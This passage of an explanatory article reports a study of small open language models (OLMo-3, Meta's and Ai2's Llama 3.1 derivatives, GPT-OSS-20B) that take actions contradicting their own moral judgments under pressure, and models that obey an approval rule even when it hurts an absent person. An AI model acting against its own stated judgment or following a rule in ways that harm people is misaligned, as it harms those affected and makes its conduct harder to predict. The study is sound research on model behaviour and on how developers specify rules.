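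OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about one in five of a subset of scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson chose these scenarios by how the model acted, so the rate across all scenarios would be lower. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same Llama 3.1 weights, and pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model and by almost nothing in Ai2's. Two training methods can thus produce moral judgments that look equally good but affect a model's conduct differently.

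Reasoning first about what was at stake narrowed the gap. Compared with doing an unrelated task of the same length, it lowered the probability of the wrong action by 8 points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Meta's model. The largest change in verdicts that Madur found was about the size of the drop in OLMo-3 and much smaller than the drop in Meta's model.

In a further set of scenarios, obeying a written rule that required approval would hurt someone who was not present. Thinking about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule. Meta's model moved towards contacting the person who could approve an exception, and the effect was only about a seventh as large as before.

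The experiment used small open models and did not test Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, but it is still a warning for both approaches. A developer who wants a model to recognize when a rule defeats its own purpose can't assume that more reasoning will be enough. Anthropic's decision to explain its reasons is a sensible response, but it needs a test that teaches one model a rule alone and another the same rule with its purpose, then compares how they handle cases where the rule and its purpose conflict.
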